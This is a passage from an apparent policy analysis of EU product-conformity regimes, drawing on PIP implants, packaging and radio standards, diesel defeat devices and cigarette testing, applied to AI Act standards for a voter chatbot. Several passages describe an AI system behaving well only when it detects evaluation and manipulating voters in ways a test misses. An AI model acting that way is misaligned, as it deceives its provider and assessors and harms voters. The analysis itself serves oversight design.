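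A better comparison may be the products without a medical purpose that the regulation also covers, such as coloured contact lenses and cosmetic skin fillers. Because they offer no medical benefit to offset a risk, they must present no risk at all, or no more than the maximum that is consistent with a high level of protection. Annex ZA covers this requirement only if the manufacturer's criteria respect that limit. In 2022 the Commission adopted common specifications for six groups of these products, including lasers for hair removal and devices that stimulate the brain. The specifications set out which risks manufacturers must analyse and what they must warn consumers about. The Commission can therefore give more detailed instructions for products that pose a risk without a medical benefit, but it knew far more about burns and infections than anyone knows about political manipulation.

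Usability testing deals with the nurse's misplaced decimal point. Under IEC 62366-1, an international standard on usability engineering, manufacturers study how people use a device and where its design leads them into mistakes. They might watch nurses program the pump, count the wrong doses and redesign the keypad. The Commission had not cited the European version of the standard by April 2025, and *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/1231* (2026) extended the list of cited standards without adding it. Manufacturers can still use it to show that they followed the state of the art, but it does not give them a presumption of conformity. A usability test works because the observer knows which dose the nurse meant to enter, whereas nobody watching a voter talk to a chatbot knows how that person should vote.

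Manufacturers also have to show that their inspections can detect a defect. *Navigating the EU AI Act* (Zanon Diaz, Brennan and Corcoran, 2025) describes how they do this when AI inspects high-risk devices on the production line. The manufacturer tests the system on a mixture of good and defective items. If the system classifies 299 in a row correctly, the manufacturer can be 95 per cent confident that it is right at least 99 per cent of the time. For a chatbot, the equivalent would be a collection of conversations that experts agree are either manipulative or harmless. Without one, a provider cannot tell whether its test misses manipulation.

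A notified body then examines the manufacturer's quality system and technical documentation, except for most devices in the lowest risk class. For a new type of morphine pump, the notified body must also send its report on the clinical evaluation to an expert panel of independent doctors and scientists. The panel can give an opinion within 60 days on whether the evidence supports the manufacturer's benefit-risk conclusion. The notified body may depart from that opinion but must justify doing so.

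After the pump goes on sale, the manufacturer must report serious incidents, keep collecting clinical data and update its benefit-risk conclusion. The notified body audits the manufacturer at least once a year. None of these checks sets a number for acceptable risk, but several let someone outside the company challenge the number it chose.

### The PIP breast implants

A third party can check a manufacturer for years and still miss a simple fraud. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) filled many of its breast implants with cheap industrial silicone instead of the approved medical gel. An estimated 300,000 to 400,000 women worldwide received PIP implants, including about 30,000 in France.

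TÜV Rheinland, a German notified body, assessed PIP's quality system. It also assessed the design of the implants after the Commission moved breast implants to the highest risk class in 2003. It visited the company eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that period it never inspected the business records or had the implants examined, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017). French authorities discovered the industrial silicone in 2010.

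Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient, received PIP implants in 2008, had them removed in 2012 and sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. She argued that if TÜV Rheinland had checked the delivery notes and invoices, it would have found that PIP was not using the approved silicone. Two German courts rejected her claim. One considered regular announced visits sufficient when there was no reason for suspicion. Germany's Federal Court of Justice then asked the EU court what the 1993 directive required of a notified body.

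The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that notified bodies had no general duty to make unannounced visits, examine devices or inspect business records, but had to act with all due diligence and remain alert. If there was evidence that a device might not comply, they had to take all the steps necessary to fulfil their duties. The court also held that notified bodies' work is meant to protect the end users of devices. National law determines whether patients can claim compensation when a notified body fails in its duties. The German court dismissed Schmitt's claim later in 2017, but the Paris Court of Appeal found in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent.

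A laboratory could have distinguished the industrial silicone from the approved gel, but the assessment route did not oblige the notified body to send it a sample. The failure was therefore not caused by the lack of a measurable property. It is evidence against relying on documents and announced visits, even for a property that is easy to test, because PIP's staff could prepare for an auditor they were expecting. An AI system that behaves well only during evaluations creates the same difficulty, and may deceive its own provider too.

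### How consistently notified bodies judge

There is little direct evidence on whether different notified bodies would reach the same verdict. They rarely assess the same file, because a manufacturer may not apply to more than one at a time for the same assessment. Manufacturers choose and pay their notified body, which gives these bodies a reason not to seem stricter than their competitors.

After the PIP scandal, the Commission issued a recommendation on audits in 2013, as the law firm Simmons & Simmons notes in *EU Court Ruling raises questions regarding Notified Body liability*. In the text, which the legal database Lexaris reproduces, the Commission acknowledged that notified bodies interpret the rules differently and behave differently. It wanted to set benchmarks for their assessments and correct the most frequent shortcomings, but it did not publish a rate of disagreement there.

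The Notified Bodies Recommendation Group likewise reported that manufacturers, notified bodies and authorities had interpreted the seven deviations differently. It proposed accepting a risk if serious harm is "unlikely" but did not define how unlikely, so two auditors could both follow its paper and still disagree about whether to accept the pump's ten deaths a year. They would at least both be judging an estimate of deaths, whereas auditors of a voter chatbot might not agree on what to count.

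Legislators tightened the rules in 2017, and notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years and normally test samples of the product. In December 2025 the Commission proposed to stop requiring new certificates every five years, according to Trevino's *Everyone Is Only Reading The MDR Half Of Europe's Reform*. RAPS's *EU Parliament’s public health committee approves MDR and IVDR revisions* reports that the European Parliament's health committee has kept most of the proposal. On 3 December 2026, the day of the committee's vote, the TÜV-Verband, the association of Germany's TÜV testing companies, warned that exemptions from the AI Act and fewer independent checks could create new risks for patients. Its members earn money from such checks, but the PIP case also gives patients a reason to want more of them.

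### What a voter chatbot would lack

The provider of a voter chatbot would share the pump manufacturer's freedom to decide which risks are acceptable, with much less outside scrutiny.

| Support for the judgement | Morphine pump | Voter chatbot under internal control |
|---|---|---|
| Outside assessment before sale | A notified body examines the quality system and documentation | None |
| Evidence from people | Clinical evaluation | Tests against metrics the provider chooses; trials with real voters are optional |
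| Benefit to weigh against the risk | Pain relief for the patient who bears the risk | No duty to show a benefit to voters |
| Usability | The manufacturer must reduce risks from use errors | No specific duty to test the chatbot with voters |
| Independent experts | A panel can review the clinical evaluation | None |
| Common specifications | The Commission may adopt them | The Commission may adopt them |
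| Follow-up after sale | Incident reports, new clinical data and yearly outside audits | Monitoring and incident reports, without regular outside audits |

The written duties after sale look similar, but they depend on someone noticing the harm. A nurse will see that a patient has stopped breathing, and the hospital can examine the pump's log. The chatbot's provider would learn little about its original estimate from an absence of complaints from voters.

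How closely an AI system is checked depends more on its legal category than on how hard its harms are to measure. A company that used a language model to build a mental-health chatbot that counted as a medical device would have to carry out a clinical evaluation and, in most cases, hire a notified body. It would not have to do either if it used the same model to build a chatbot that influences how people vote.

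## Qualitative standards that were challenged or restricted: packaging and radio equipment

EU authorities have had to judge other standards that, like ISO 14971, set no numerical limits. Belgium and Denmark challenged a set of packaging standards in 2000, and the Commission restricted the cybersecurity standards for radio equipment in 2025. In both cases the Commission accepted clauses that rely on a manufacturer's documented judgement. It refused a presumption of conformity where a standard omitted a quantity that the law called for, allowed products to lack the required protection, or gave people too little protection.

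### The minimum adequate amount of packaging

The European Parliament and Council (1994) adopted Directive 94/62/EC on packaging and packaging waste as a New Approach law. One of its essential requirements limits the volume and weight of packaging to the "minimum adequate amount" for safety, hygiene and consumer acceptance. No single number could set this limit, because a television needs more protection than a packet of cereal.

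CEN, which wrote the supporting standards, turned the requirement into a documented procedure in EN 13428. The producer of a cereal box works through ten performance criteria, such as protecting the product, filling the box, transport, safety, marketing and acceptance by consumers. For each one, the producer works out how much lighter or smaller the box could be before it failed that criterion. The criterion that prevents any further reduction is the "critical area". Suppose thinner card would still keep the cereal fresh but would collapse at the bottom of a stacked pallet. Transport is then the critical area, and the producer records the evidence, such as the results of a crush test. If the producer finds no critical area, the box could still be lighter or smaller, so the box does not comply.

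An inspector can repeat a crush test, but it is much harder to check a producer's claim that marketing is the critical area because shoppers would overlook a smaller box. The inspector would need market research to refute this claim, and the producer has usually done more of it than the inspector.

### The objections of 2000

CEN offered the Commission five packaging standards in 2000. Belgium formally objected to all five and Denmark to four, arguing that the standards did not fully meet the directive's essential requirements. The Commission consulted a committee of member states and ruled on each standard separately in its *Commission Decision of 28 June 2001* (2001/524/EC).

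| Standard | Requirement in the directive | The Commission's finding | Reference published? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EN 13428, prevention | Minimum adequate weight and volume; as few hazardous substances as possible | No failure established, except on hazardous substances | Yes, with a warning |
| EN 13429, reuse | Packaging that survives a number of trips | No minimum number of trips and no test method | No |
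| EN 13430, recycling | A certain percentage by weight must be recyclable | No percentage, and no objective treatment of materials that hinder recycling | No |
| EN 13431, energy recovery | A minimum calorific value, the heat released by burning | No adequate minimum value, and no objective treatment of problem materials | No |
| EN 13432, composting | Packaging that biodegrades | No failure established | Yes |

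The directive referred to a number of trips, a percentage and a minimum calorific value without giving figures for them, and the three standards that the Commission rejected did not adequately supply those figures. This was true even of EN 13431, whose title includes the phrase "specification of minimum inferior calorific value".

EN 13432, which passed without reservation, sets many numerical limits. For instance, at least 90 per cent of the material must biodegrade within six months, and after twelve weeks of composting no more than 10 per cent may remain in pieces larger than 2 millimetres.

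The procedure for finding a critical area also passed, although it contains no limit. The Commission wrote that it was "unable to ascertain" that EN 13428 failed the requirements on weight and volume. It did not explain why the procedure would lead to the minimum adequate amount of packaging. The double negative suggests the objecting countries had to show the standard was inadequate, rather than CEN having to prove it worked.

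The decision also contradicts itself. Its first article excludes only the requirement on hazardous substances from the presumption of conformity, but a note in the annex excludes the requirement on weight and volume as well. A producer who relied on the note would have concluded that the critical-area procedure gave no presumption of conformity. The European Commission's *Second Standardization Mandate to CEN* (2001), issued five months later, mentions only the exception for hazardous substances.

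### Revised standards and weak enforcement

In that mandate, the Commission told CEN to add to the reuse standard a number of trips, adjusted to the type of packaging where appropriate, and tests to demonstrate it. The recycling standard needed percentages that differed by material. The energy standard needed a minimum calorific value, which the Commission thought CEN could derive from data and calculations already in the text. For EN 13428, the Commission asked for methods of measuring heavy metals and other dangerous substances, but did not ask CEN to change the critical-area procedure or restrict the reasons a producer could give.

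The revised standards date from July 2004, according to a list published by DIN, the German standards body, while EN 13432 kept its text from 2000. The Commission published the references in February 2005. It had rejected the earlier recycling clause for lacking a percentage. Under the revised recycling standard, the producer declares what percentage of its packaging is recyclable, but the standard sets no minimum. CEN's *EN 13427:2004* (2004), the umbrella standard that explains how to use the others, includes a clause on documenting the assessment.

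France, the United Kingdom and the Czech Republic were among the few countries that set up procedures for checking these documents. In 2010 trading standards officers in Lincolnshire, England, took the supermarket chain Sainsbury's to court over the packaging of a beef joint, but later dropped the case. When legislators amended the directive in 2018, they told the Commission to examine whether it could reinforce the essential requirements, including by "strengthening their enforcement".

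Packaging waste grew from about 150 kilograms per person in 2009 to almost 190 in 2021. More online shopping and takeaway food contributed to this, so the increase is weak evidence against EN 13428. The lack of inspections is also ambiguous evidence. Vague requirements discourage authorities from bringing cases, but an authority with little money for inspecting packaging might not have enforced a numerical limit either.

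### The numbers in the 2025 regulation

Regulation (EU) 2025/40 replaced most of the directive and has applied generally since 12 August 2026. It contains many more numerical limits, although most apply later.

| Property | Limit | Starting date |
|---|---|---|
| PFAS, a group of persistent chemicals, in food packaging | 25 parts per billion for any single substance, with further limits for totals | 12 August 2026 |
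| Empty space in grouped, transport and e-commerce packaging | At most 50 per cent | 1 January 2030, or three years after the calculation rules take effect, if later |
| Recyclability by weight | At least 70 per cent, rising to 80 per cent in 2038 | 1 January 2030, or two years after the detailed rules take effect, if later |
| Recycled content in plastic packaging | 10 to 35 per cent, depending on the type, rising to 25 to 65 per cent in 2040 | 1 January 2030, or three years after the calculation rules take effect, if later |

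The limit on empty space is the closest to the old requirement on volume. If a retailer ships 4 litres of goods in a 10-litre box, 60 per cent of the box is empty and the retailer breaks the rule. Paper and air cushions count as empty space, so the retailer cannot comply by adding them. To check compliance, an inspector only needs to measure the box and its contents.

Legislators kept part of the requirement qualitative. From 2030 manufacturers must still limit packaging's weight and volume to the minimum it needs to function, and must document what prevents a further reduction. But marketing and consumer acceptance are no longer performance criteria. The regulation also bans features that only make a product look bigger, such as false bottoms and double walls, with exceptions for some protected designs.

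The Commission must also request new standards that set maximum weights and volumes for the most common types of packaging. It must set a minimum number of trips for common reusable formats, more than 25 years after it rejected EN 13429 for lacking one.

The 2018 amendment shows that weak enforcement was part of the reason for the reform. In the recital on minimisation, however, legislators cited reducing waste and making packaging more circular, not weak enforcement, as reasons for tightening the rules. They added that marketing and consumer acceptance should not justify extra packaging on their own. Legislators were therefore at least as concerned about the justifications the old standard allowed as about its lack of numbers.

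### Decision trees for cybersecurity

The EU's Radio Equipment Directive covers products that communicate by radio, from baby monitors to payment terminals. Since 1 August 2025, many of them have had to meet essential requirements related to cybersecurity. They must not harm networks, they must protect personal data and privacy, and, if they handle money, they must protect against fraud. CEN and CENELEC wrote a three-part standard, EN 18031, with one part for each requirement.

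Part 1, CEN/CENELEC's *Common security requirements for radio equipment* (2024), breaks the duty to protect networks into eleven groups of requirements, such as access control, passwords and software updates. For most requirements, the manufacturer follows a decision tree for each item that needs protection and records a justification for the path it took.

For the settings of a home router, the manufacturer asks in turn whether the router is meant to let the public access them, whether the surroundings already keep unauthorised people away, and whether a law rules out access control. If any answer is yes, the requirement does not apply to the settings. If all three are no, the router passes if it controls access to the settings and fails if it does not.

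The justification must fit the product. Under the standard's guidance, a router may not need access control for its pairing button if everyone who can reach the button is authorised to press it. The same argument may not work for the router's wireless network, which a stranger in the street may be able to reach.

An assessor then checks the manufacturer's work in up to three ways. The first is to read the justifications, and the product fails if one is missing or incorrect. The second is to look for things the manufacturer left out, for example by scanning the router for undocumented connections. The third is to test whether the protection works, such as by sending the router malformed data.

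Even the practical tests seldom involve a limit. The standard requires passwords to withstand brute-force attacks, in which an attacker tries one password after another. If the manufacturer relies on delays between attempts, the tester enters wrong passwords and measures the delays, but the standard sets no minimum delay. The measurement confirms that the router behaves as the manufacturer described, but whether the delay is long enough is a matter of judgement.

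CEN and CENELEC acknowledge this limitation in an annex. They explain that security has no equivalent of a thermometer and no strict definition of "when good is good enough". Two evaluators may disagree about what is appropriate for the same product. Repeating a test may not settle the disagreement, because testing tools are constantly updated and may find a new weakness the second time. CEN and CENELEC conclude that the standard's approach improves assessments but cannot solve the problem.

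### The four restrictions

The Commission cited all three parts in January 2025, six months before the requirements began to apply. *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/138* (2025) attached four restrictions to them. The Commission found the problems in its own assessment, so no member state had to lodge a formal objection.

Manufacturers may assess their own products against the cybersecurity requirements only if they apply the relevant parts of EN 18031 and no restriction on the standard affects the product. The European Commission's *Guidance on the application of the harmonised standards series EN 18031:2024* explains the consequences of each restriction.

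The sections headed "rationale" and "guidance" give no presumption of conformity in any of the three parts. They explain why a risk matters and suggest solutions, but set no requirements for the product. This restriction only clarifies that the sections are informative, so a manufacturer can still assess its own product.

**Passwords.** The standard requires a default password to be strong and unique to each device, unless the user has to change it before or on first use. Other passwords have similar safeguards. But under a note to both clauses, the user "can choose to not use any password". The Commission decided that a product offering this choice would not deal properly with the risk of unauthorised access. The restriction applies to all three parts of the standard. A manufacturer keeps the presumption of conformity and the right to self-assessment if its product does not offer the choice.

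**Parental control.** Part 2 covers toys and childcare products, among others. It lets manufacturers choose between several types of access control, including one that sets permissions by the user's role and one that lets the owner of a resource decide who may use it. The Commission found that some types might not be compatible with control by a parent or guardian. The manufacturer of a connected doll can therefore assess it without a third party only if the chosen type gives parents or guardians that control.

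Part 3 of CEN/CENELEC's *Common security requirements for radio equipment* (2024), which covers equipment that processes money, has assessment criteria for four ways of checking that an update is genuine. A payment terminal might verify a digital signature, use a secure connection to the supplier, combine access control with a check that nobody has altered the file, or use some other method. The Commission considered that none of these is sufficient on its own to protect financial assets.

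This last restriction is the strictest because the manufacturer cannot avoid it by changing the design. A notified body must assess even a terminal that combines two of the methods. When the Commission issued its guidance, 24 notified bodies were qualified to do this.

If a standard under the AI Act were similarly restricted, the provider of a voter chatbot would lose the presumption of conformity for the restricted part but could still carry out its own assessment of the chatbot. The provider of an emotion-recognition system would need an outside assessment of the restricted part.

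Amendments to the list of cited radio standards in August and December 2025 concerned other standards and did not change these restrictions. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2026/339* (2026) will end the requirements themselves on 11 December 2027. From that day the Cyber Resilience Act, a general law on the security of digital products, will apply in full and cover the same issues. Authorities will still be able to enforce the old rules against equipment that manufacturers put on the market before then.

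### What made a clause unacceptable

The Commission did not reject any of these clauses simply for lacking a numerical limit. It accepted the critical-area procedure in 2001. In 2025 it placed no restriction on the requirement to withstand brute-force attacks, or on many requirements to follow "best practice", which the standard defines as measures shown to provide appropriate security for the use in question. A standard on manipulation could therefore be cited even if it had no unit for measuring manipulation.

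A missing number mattered where the packaging directive itself referred to a quantity. This precedent helps those who want thresholds in AI standards, because Article 9 of the AI Act also mentions thresholds. But the match is not exact, because the directive required packaging to have a property that depended on a number the Commission had asked CEN to supply, whereas Article 9 leaves room for the provider of a voter chatbot to set its own thresholds.

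The problem with the password clause was that its note made passwords optional, so a product could comply without the protection the clause was supposed to provide. The outcome was still verifiable, because an inspector can easily see whether a product works without a password. The Commission could spot a similar loophole in an AI standard without measuring manipulation. For example, it could refuse a presumption of conformity if a clause required a voter chatbot to reveal which party was paying for it but let the campaign switch the notice off.

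The Commission judged the update criteria too weak to protect money, even though they contain some of the most concrete tests in the standard. A tester tries to install updates that are unsigned, have an altered signature or are signed by an unauthorised person, and the terminal must refuse them all. Two laboratories should get the same results, but the Commission's judgment shows that a reproducible test does not guarantee an adequate level of safety. The Commission could draw on what security experts know about how attackers get past a single safeguard. It would find it harder to recognise that a standard on manipulation was too lenient.

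The packaging case shows why an AI standard should limit the reasons a provider can give for not reducing a risk further. Under EN 13428, a company could cite marketing as the reason it could not use less packaging for a product such as cereal, and the Commission did not object to this in 2001. Legislators removed marketing from the list of acceptable reasons only in 2025. Under a similar AI standard, the provider of a voter chatbot might document that it could not reduce the risk of manipulation any further because a safer chatbot would win fewer votes.

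## Numerical limits that products met while the harm continued: diesel cars and cigarettes

Diesel cars and filter cigarettes passed EU tests for years, while cars on the road emitted several times the permitted amount of pollution and smokers inhaled far more tar than the tests recorded. These are difficult cases for supporters of thresholds, who expect a number to protect people better than a company's documented judgement because two laboratories can check it and get the same answer. EU legislators wrote the limits into law and prescribed the test methods, so neither case involves a presumption of conformity from a harmonised standard.

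### How diesel cars passed the test

Nitrogen oxides, or NOx, are gases that irritate the lungs and help form smog. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 715/2007* (2007) limited a diesel car's NOx emissions to 180 milligrams per kilometre under the Euro 5 standard, which applied to new models from 2009. Euro 6 cut the limit to 80 milligrams for new models from 2014, according to *Legislation on vehicles and fuels*, a summary by the Swedish environmental group AirClim.

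To get a model approved, the manufacturer had to show in a laboratory that the car met the limit. The car stood on rollers in a room at 20 to 30°C while a driver followed a fixed sequence of speeds for about 20 minutes, covering 11 kilometres at an average of 34 kilometres an hour. The sequence was public and the same for every car, which made the results comparable but also made the test easy to recognise.

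Volkswagen fitted about 11 million cars worldwide with software that detected emissions tests. The software monitored the car's speed, the position of the steering wheel, the air pressure and how long the engine had been running. During a test, the car runs on rollers, nobody steers, and the speeds follow a published sequence. When the readings matched a test, the software ran the emission controls at full strength, and at other times it reduced them. American regulators exposed the practice in September 2015.

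The manufacturer had a practical reason to do this. One of the controls, exhaust gas recirculation, sends part of the exhaust back into the engine. This lowers the combustion temperature, so less NOx forms, but it also leaves soot behind. An expert in a French investigation found that the cars would have produced significantly less NOx if recirculation had worked on the road as it did in the approval tests, according to a court press release reproduced by the Debrecen Sun, a Hungarian news site. But the engines would have clogged sooner and needed more frequent and expensive maintenance.

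Cheating software was only part of the problem. In 2016 the UK's Department for Transport measured popular diesel models on the road. The Euro 5 cars emitted an average of 1,135 milligrams of nitrogen oxides per kilometre and the Euro 6 cars 500, both about six times their respective limits. The department found no sign that any manufacturer except the Volkswagen group had programmed its cars to recognise the test. Several manufacturers said they reduced exhaust recirculation in cold weather to protect the engine, a reduction that a laboratory test at 20°C would not reveal.

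### The ban on defeat devices

Volkswagen's cars met the numerical limit in the prescribed test but broke a rule that contains no number, the 2007 regulation's ban on defeat devices. The regulation defines a defeat device as any element of design that senses conditions such as temperature or speed and uses them to make the emission controls less effective in normal use. The ban exempts devices needed to protect the engine against damage or accident and to keep the car safe to drive.

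The Court of Justice ruled on the French case, C-693/18, on 17 December 2020. According to a law firm's summary, Sidley's *European Court of Justice Ruling on Defeat Devices in Diesel Vehicles* (2021), a device that improves the emission controls during approval tests is a defeat device, even if the same improvement occasionally occurs in normal driving. Preventing the engine from ageing or clogging up does not justify such a device.

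In *GSMB Invest* (2022), the Court of Justice of the European Union then considered software that did not need to recognise the test. The software ran exhaust recirculation at full strength only between 15 and 33°C and below an altitude of 1,000 metres. Those conditions included the laboratory but excluded much of an ordinary year's driving in Europe. The Court held that the software was also a defeat device, and that the exception could not cover a device that would have to operate for most of the year.

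Judges had to decide what counts as normal use and how much protection an engine needs, so the numerical NOx limit depended on a qualitative rule to be meaningful. In a later Volkswagen case, the Court added that a manufacturer remains liable for an unlawful defeat device even if an authority has approved the model. According to Agence Europe's *Court of Justice of European Union interprets right to compensation*, this is because approval does not necessarily mean that the authority has confirmed the manufacturer's own assessment of the device.

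### Testing on the road

The European Parliament investigated and blamed both weak tests and weak enforcement, according to the Joint Research Centre. The main fix was a second test, Real Driving Emissions, in which a car carries portable measuring equipment on public roads. Traffic, hills and weather vary between trips, so software can't recognise the test from a fixed driving sequence.

The limit stayed at 80 milligrams, but legislators let cars exceed it on the road by a margin called a conformity factor. The European Commission's Q&A *Clean Mobility* describes this as the permitted discrepancy between the laboratory limit and the road result. The ICCT (2016), a research organisation on clean transport, lists the first two factors as 2.1 and then 1.5. DieselNet's *EU*, a technical guide, records how regulators later tightened the factor.

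| New models from | Conformity factor | NOx allowed on the road |
|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 2.1 | 168 mg/km |
| January 2020 | 1.43 (originally 1.5) | 114 mg/km |
| September 2023 | 1.1 | 88 mg/km |

The Commission justified the margin by the measurement uncertainty of portable equipment. Critics thought a factor of 2.1 was far more than this uncertainty required. *EU must withdraw carmakers’ ‘license to pollute’*, by the campaign group Transport & Environment, attributes the figure to pressure from national governments. The EU's General Court ruled in December 2018 that the Commission had no power to relax the limit in this way, but the Court of Justice set that judgment aside in 2022 because the cities that brought the case were not entitled to sue.

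Emissions fell substantially. Deutsche Umwelthilfe, a German environmental group, lists diesels approved under the new procedure that still exceeded 80 milligrams, including a Ford Focus that emitted 119. The group meant this as criticism, but 119 is less than a quarter of the average the British tests had found for Euro 6 cars, though the comparison is rough because the routes and models differed. According to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Clean Mobility*, the Joint Research Centre later concluded from more than 550 tests of the measuring equipment that the margin for NOx could shrink further.

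The improvement came slowly. The Commission began work on tougher tests in 2007, ten years before new models had to pass one on the road, and cars approved in the meantime stayed in use. Manufacturers then had to fit controls that worked outside the laboratory, but for the first few years new models could legally emit twice the limit on the road. *On road vehicle emissions beyond RDE conditions* (2019), which measured 21 cars, notes that the road test still excludes certain driving situations. Independent testers can now also check cars already in use, under rules that the European Union adapted in 2023.

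### How the smoking machine underestimates tar

The EU's Tobacco Products Directive limits the smoke of one cigarette to 10 milligrams of tar, 1 milligram of nicotine and 10 milligrams of carbon monoxide. Manufacturers measure these amounts on a smoking machine, following ISO standards. The machine takes one 35-millilitre puff a minute.

Many cigarette filters have a ring of tiny ventilation holes. On the testing machine the holes stay open, so each puff draws in fresh air that dilutes the smoke. Smokers often cover the holes with their fingers or lips, and they take larger and more frequent puffs than the machine does. The World Health Organization's "intense" method comes closer to this behaviour by blocking the holes and taking a 55-millilitre puff every 30 seconds.

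The Dutch public health institute, RIVM, used the intense method to test 20 cigarettes from each filter cigarette brand sold in the Netherlands. RIVM's *What exactly do cigarette smokers inhale?* (2023) compares the results with the ISO figures that manufacturers had declared. Tar was 1.7 to 17 times higher, nicotine 1.2 to 11 times and carbon monoxide 2 to 15 times. Every brand exceeded 10 milligrams of tar, even after RIVM allowed for measurement error. Dutch News' *Tar, nicotine in cigarettes far exceed official test results* (2018) reported that an earlier RIVM test of 100 brands had found an even larger gap, with 26 times the declared tar in one brand.

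These results do not mean that the cigarettes were illegal. Legislators chose the 10-milligram limit together with the ISO method, and they might have set a higher limit for a harsher test. But the ISO method also ranks brands wrongly, and changing the limit could not correct that. Three brands from RIVM's 2023 data illustrate this.

| Brand | Tar, ISO / intense (mg) | Nicotine, ISO / intense (mg) | Carbon monoxide, ISO / intense (mg) |
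|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro Prime | 1 / 17 | 0.1 / 1.0 | 2 / 22 |
| Karelia S crème | 3 / 30 | 0.4 / 2.8 | 2 / 30 |
| Marlboro Red | 10 / 28 | 0.7 / 1.9 | 10 / 26 |

The Karelia cigarette produces less than a third as much tar as Marlboro Red when measured by the legal method, but slightly more when the filter ventilation holes are blocked. Lowering the tar limit to 5 milligrams would ban Marlboro Red and leave the Karelia on sale.

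The intense method is also imperfect, because no machine can match the way every person smokes. TabakNee's *So the tobacco industry can just keep on cheating?* (2026), from the campaigners who took the Dutch authorities to court over the issue, puts actual emissions at two to three times the official figures on average. That gap is much smaller than the largest RIVM found, but it still puts many brands far above the emission limits.

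RIVM wants the intense method written into the law. The change is technically easy, since the method exists and a public laboratory has already applied it to the whole Dutch market. It is harder legally because using the new method with the current limits would ban practically every filter cigarette on sale, so legislators would have to decide again how much tar to allow. The Dutch state secretary for health, in the Tweede Kamer's *Tabaksbeleid* (2023), called the intense method much more realistic and noted that the tobacco industry had developed the prescribed one. The country's food safety authority nevertheless had to apply the prescribed method, and the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled in April 2026 that campaigners with access to the ISO standards could not insist on another.

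Since 2016, EU legislators have barred manufacturers from printing the yields on packets, because the figures led smokers to believe that some cigarettes were less harmful. Cigarettes must still meet the yield limits to be sold. The European Commission's *Evaluation of the Tobacco Products Directive* (2026) accepts that the limits may understate what smokers inhale. The Commission has not confirmed whether it will propose a revised directive in December, according to Clearing the Air's *Commission declines to confirm December timetable for EU nicotine rules*.

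### Two failures that need different repairs

Volkswagen's cars emitted little NOx in the laboratory, and the instruments there accurately measured the right gas, but the cars emitted more on the road. A cigarette cannot detect a test, and its construction is the same on a smoking machine as in a smoker's hand, but the machine measures something different from what people inhale.

A fix for one of these failures may not fix the other. Surprise inspections might have caught Volkswagen, but an inspector who tested cigarettes from a random shop on the ISO machine would get the same low yields as the manufacturer. Better laboratory instruments would not have caught Volkswagen, because its cars were clean in the laboratory.

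Manufacturers can also exploit a poor test without deceiving anyone during it. A cigarette designer who adds ventilation holes, or an engineer who limits exhaust recirculation to mild weather, has fitted the product to the test conditions. This becomes easier the more precisely a law fixes those conditions, which is a reason to vary the test, as the road procedure does, and accept slightly less repeatable results.

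Neither case supports dropping numbers altogether. The British officials could report that cars emitted six times the limit because the law set one. If the law had required only "appropriate" emissions, as the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy, each manufacturer could have argued that its own level was appropriate. The limit did protect people once testers measured NOx on the road.

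### What an AI test could share with each

A behaviour test for a voter chatbot could fail in the same ways as the diesel and cigarette tests. Some AI models can recognise when they are being tested, and such a chatbot might put less pressure on simulated voters than on real ones. A standard could borrow the definition of a defeat device, which depends on what a design does, not on what anyone intended. It could then reject any chatbot whose safeguards work better under evaluation than in normal use. Articles 8 to 15 of the AI Act do not explicitly ban such designs. A ban would be harder to enforce than it is for cars, because investigators could examine software that Volkswagen's engineers had written, whereas a chatbot may have learned the behaviour in training.

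The equivalent of a road test would be to examine a sample of the chatbot's real conversations while protecting the voters' privacy. This would help catch a chatbot that behaves well only in tests, but not one that causes harm the assessor isn't measuring. A chatbot that manipulated voters with true statements would meet a cap on false statements both in the laboratory and in real conversations, just as a ventilated cigarette passes the ISO machine test wherever the inspector buys it.

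The failure of the cigarette test is therefore the more serious one for manipulation. Outsiders exposed the problems with both products because they could take independent measurements. NOx can be measured on a motorway and compared with the laboratory result, and anyone with a smoking machine can tape over the holes in a filter and measure the tar again. If a manipulation score were as misleading as the ISO tar figure, assessors would have no agreed second measurement to prove it.

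## What the JTC 21 standards require

The Commission has asked CEN and CENELEC for standards on ten subjects, from risk management to cybersecurity, but not for a limit on manipulation or a way to test for it. So far it appears to have cited only the standard on quality management. The draft on risk management, which matters most for manipulation, leaves each provider to decide how much risk is acceptable. An assessor could check whether the provider decided this in advance and kept to it, but the draft sets no level of risk for judging the decision itself.

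### What the Commission asked for

The current request is the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025). It replaced the request of May 2023 because legislators had finished the AI Act and the standards bodies had reported significant delays. The Commission kept the ten subjects and gave CEN and CENELEC a deadline of 31 August 2025, ten weeks later. The first standard appeared almost a year after that deadline.

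The request covers the requirements for high-risk systems in Articles 9 to 15 of the AI Act, the provider's quality management system under Article 17 and the assessment procedures under Article 43. It leaves out Article 5, so it covers manipulation only as a risk to fundamental rights that the provider of a high-risk system must manage.

The Commission accepts technical specifications based on technology, process or methodology. Defenders of process standards, such as Bisconti and Galisai, can therefore point out that a standard does not have to prescribe a level of performance to meet the request. But "where applicable", the standard must also contain "objectively verifiable criteria" and practical methods for assessing compliance. The Commission does not explain when this applies.

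A criterion can be objectively verifiable without being numerical. For example, a standard could require a voter chatbot to name the party paying for it. If the standard instead required "appropriate measures against manipulation", two assessors could disagree about the same chatbot and neither could prove the other wrong.

The standards must also reflect the state of the art. The European Commission defines this as consolidated findings that practitioners accept as good practice. It need not include research that is still experimental, so JTC 21 can leave out a new benchmark for manipulation until researchers broadly agree that it works.

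The request defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform the task its makers designed it for. The provider of a chatbot designed to win votes for a party could therefore report accuracy as the share of undecided voters who say after a conversation that they will support the party, even if the chatbot manipulated some of them. The Commission also wants providers to consider risks to fundamental rights when they choose accuracy metrics, so an assessor could object if the provider used only this one.

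CEN and CENELEC may write specifications for particular sectors, and the Commission mentions biometric systems as a possible special case. The Commission does not require a specification for elections, so it is optional to write the supplementary standard, with its own thresholds, that Bisconti and Galisai would want for a use like this.

The request is stricter about Annex ZA. A clause that only refers to another standard may not be listed there as covering the legal requirement that the other standard addresses. A general standard therefore cannot create a presumption of conformity on manipulation by referring to another document for the difficult questions.

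### Why standards for organisations did not fit

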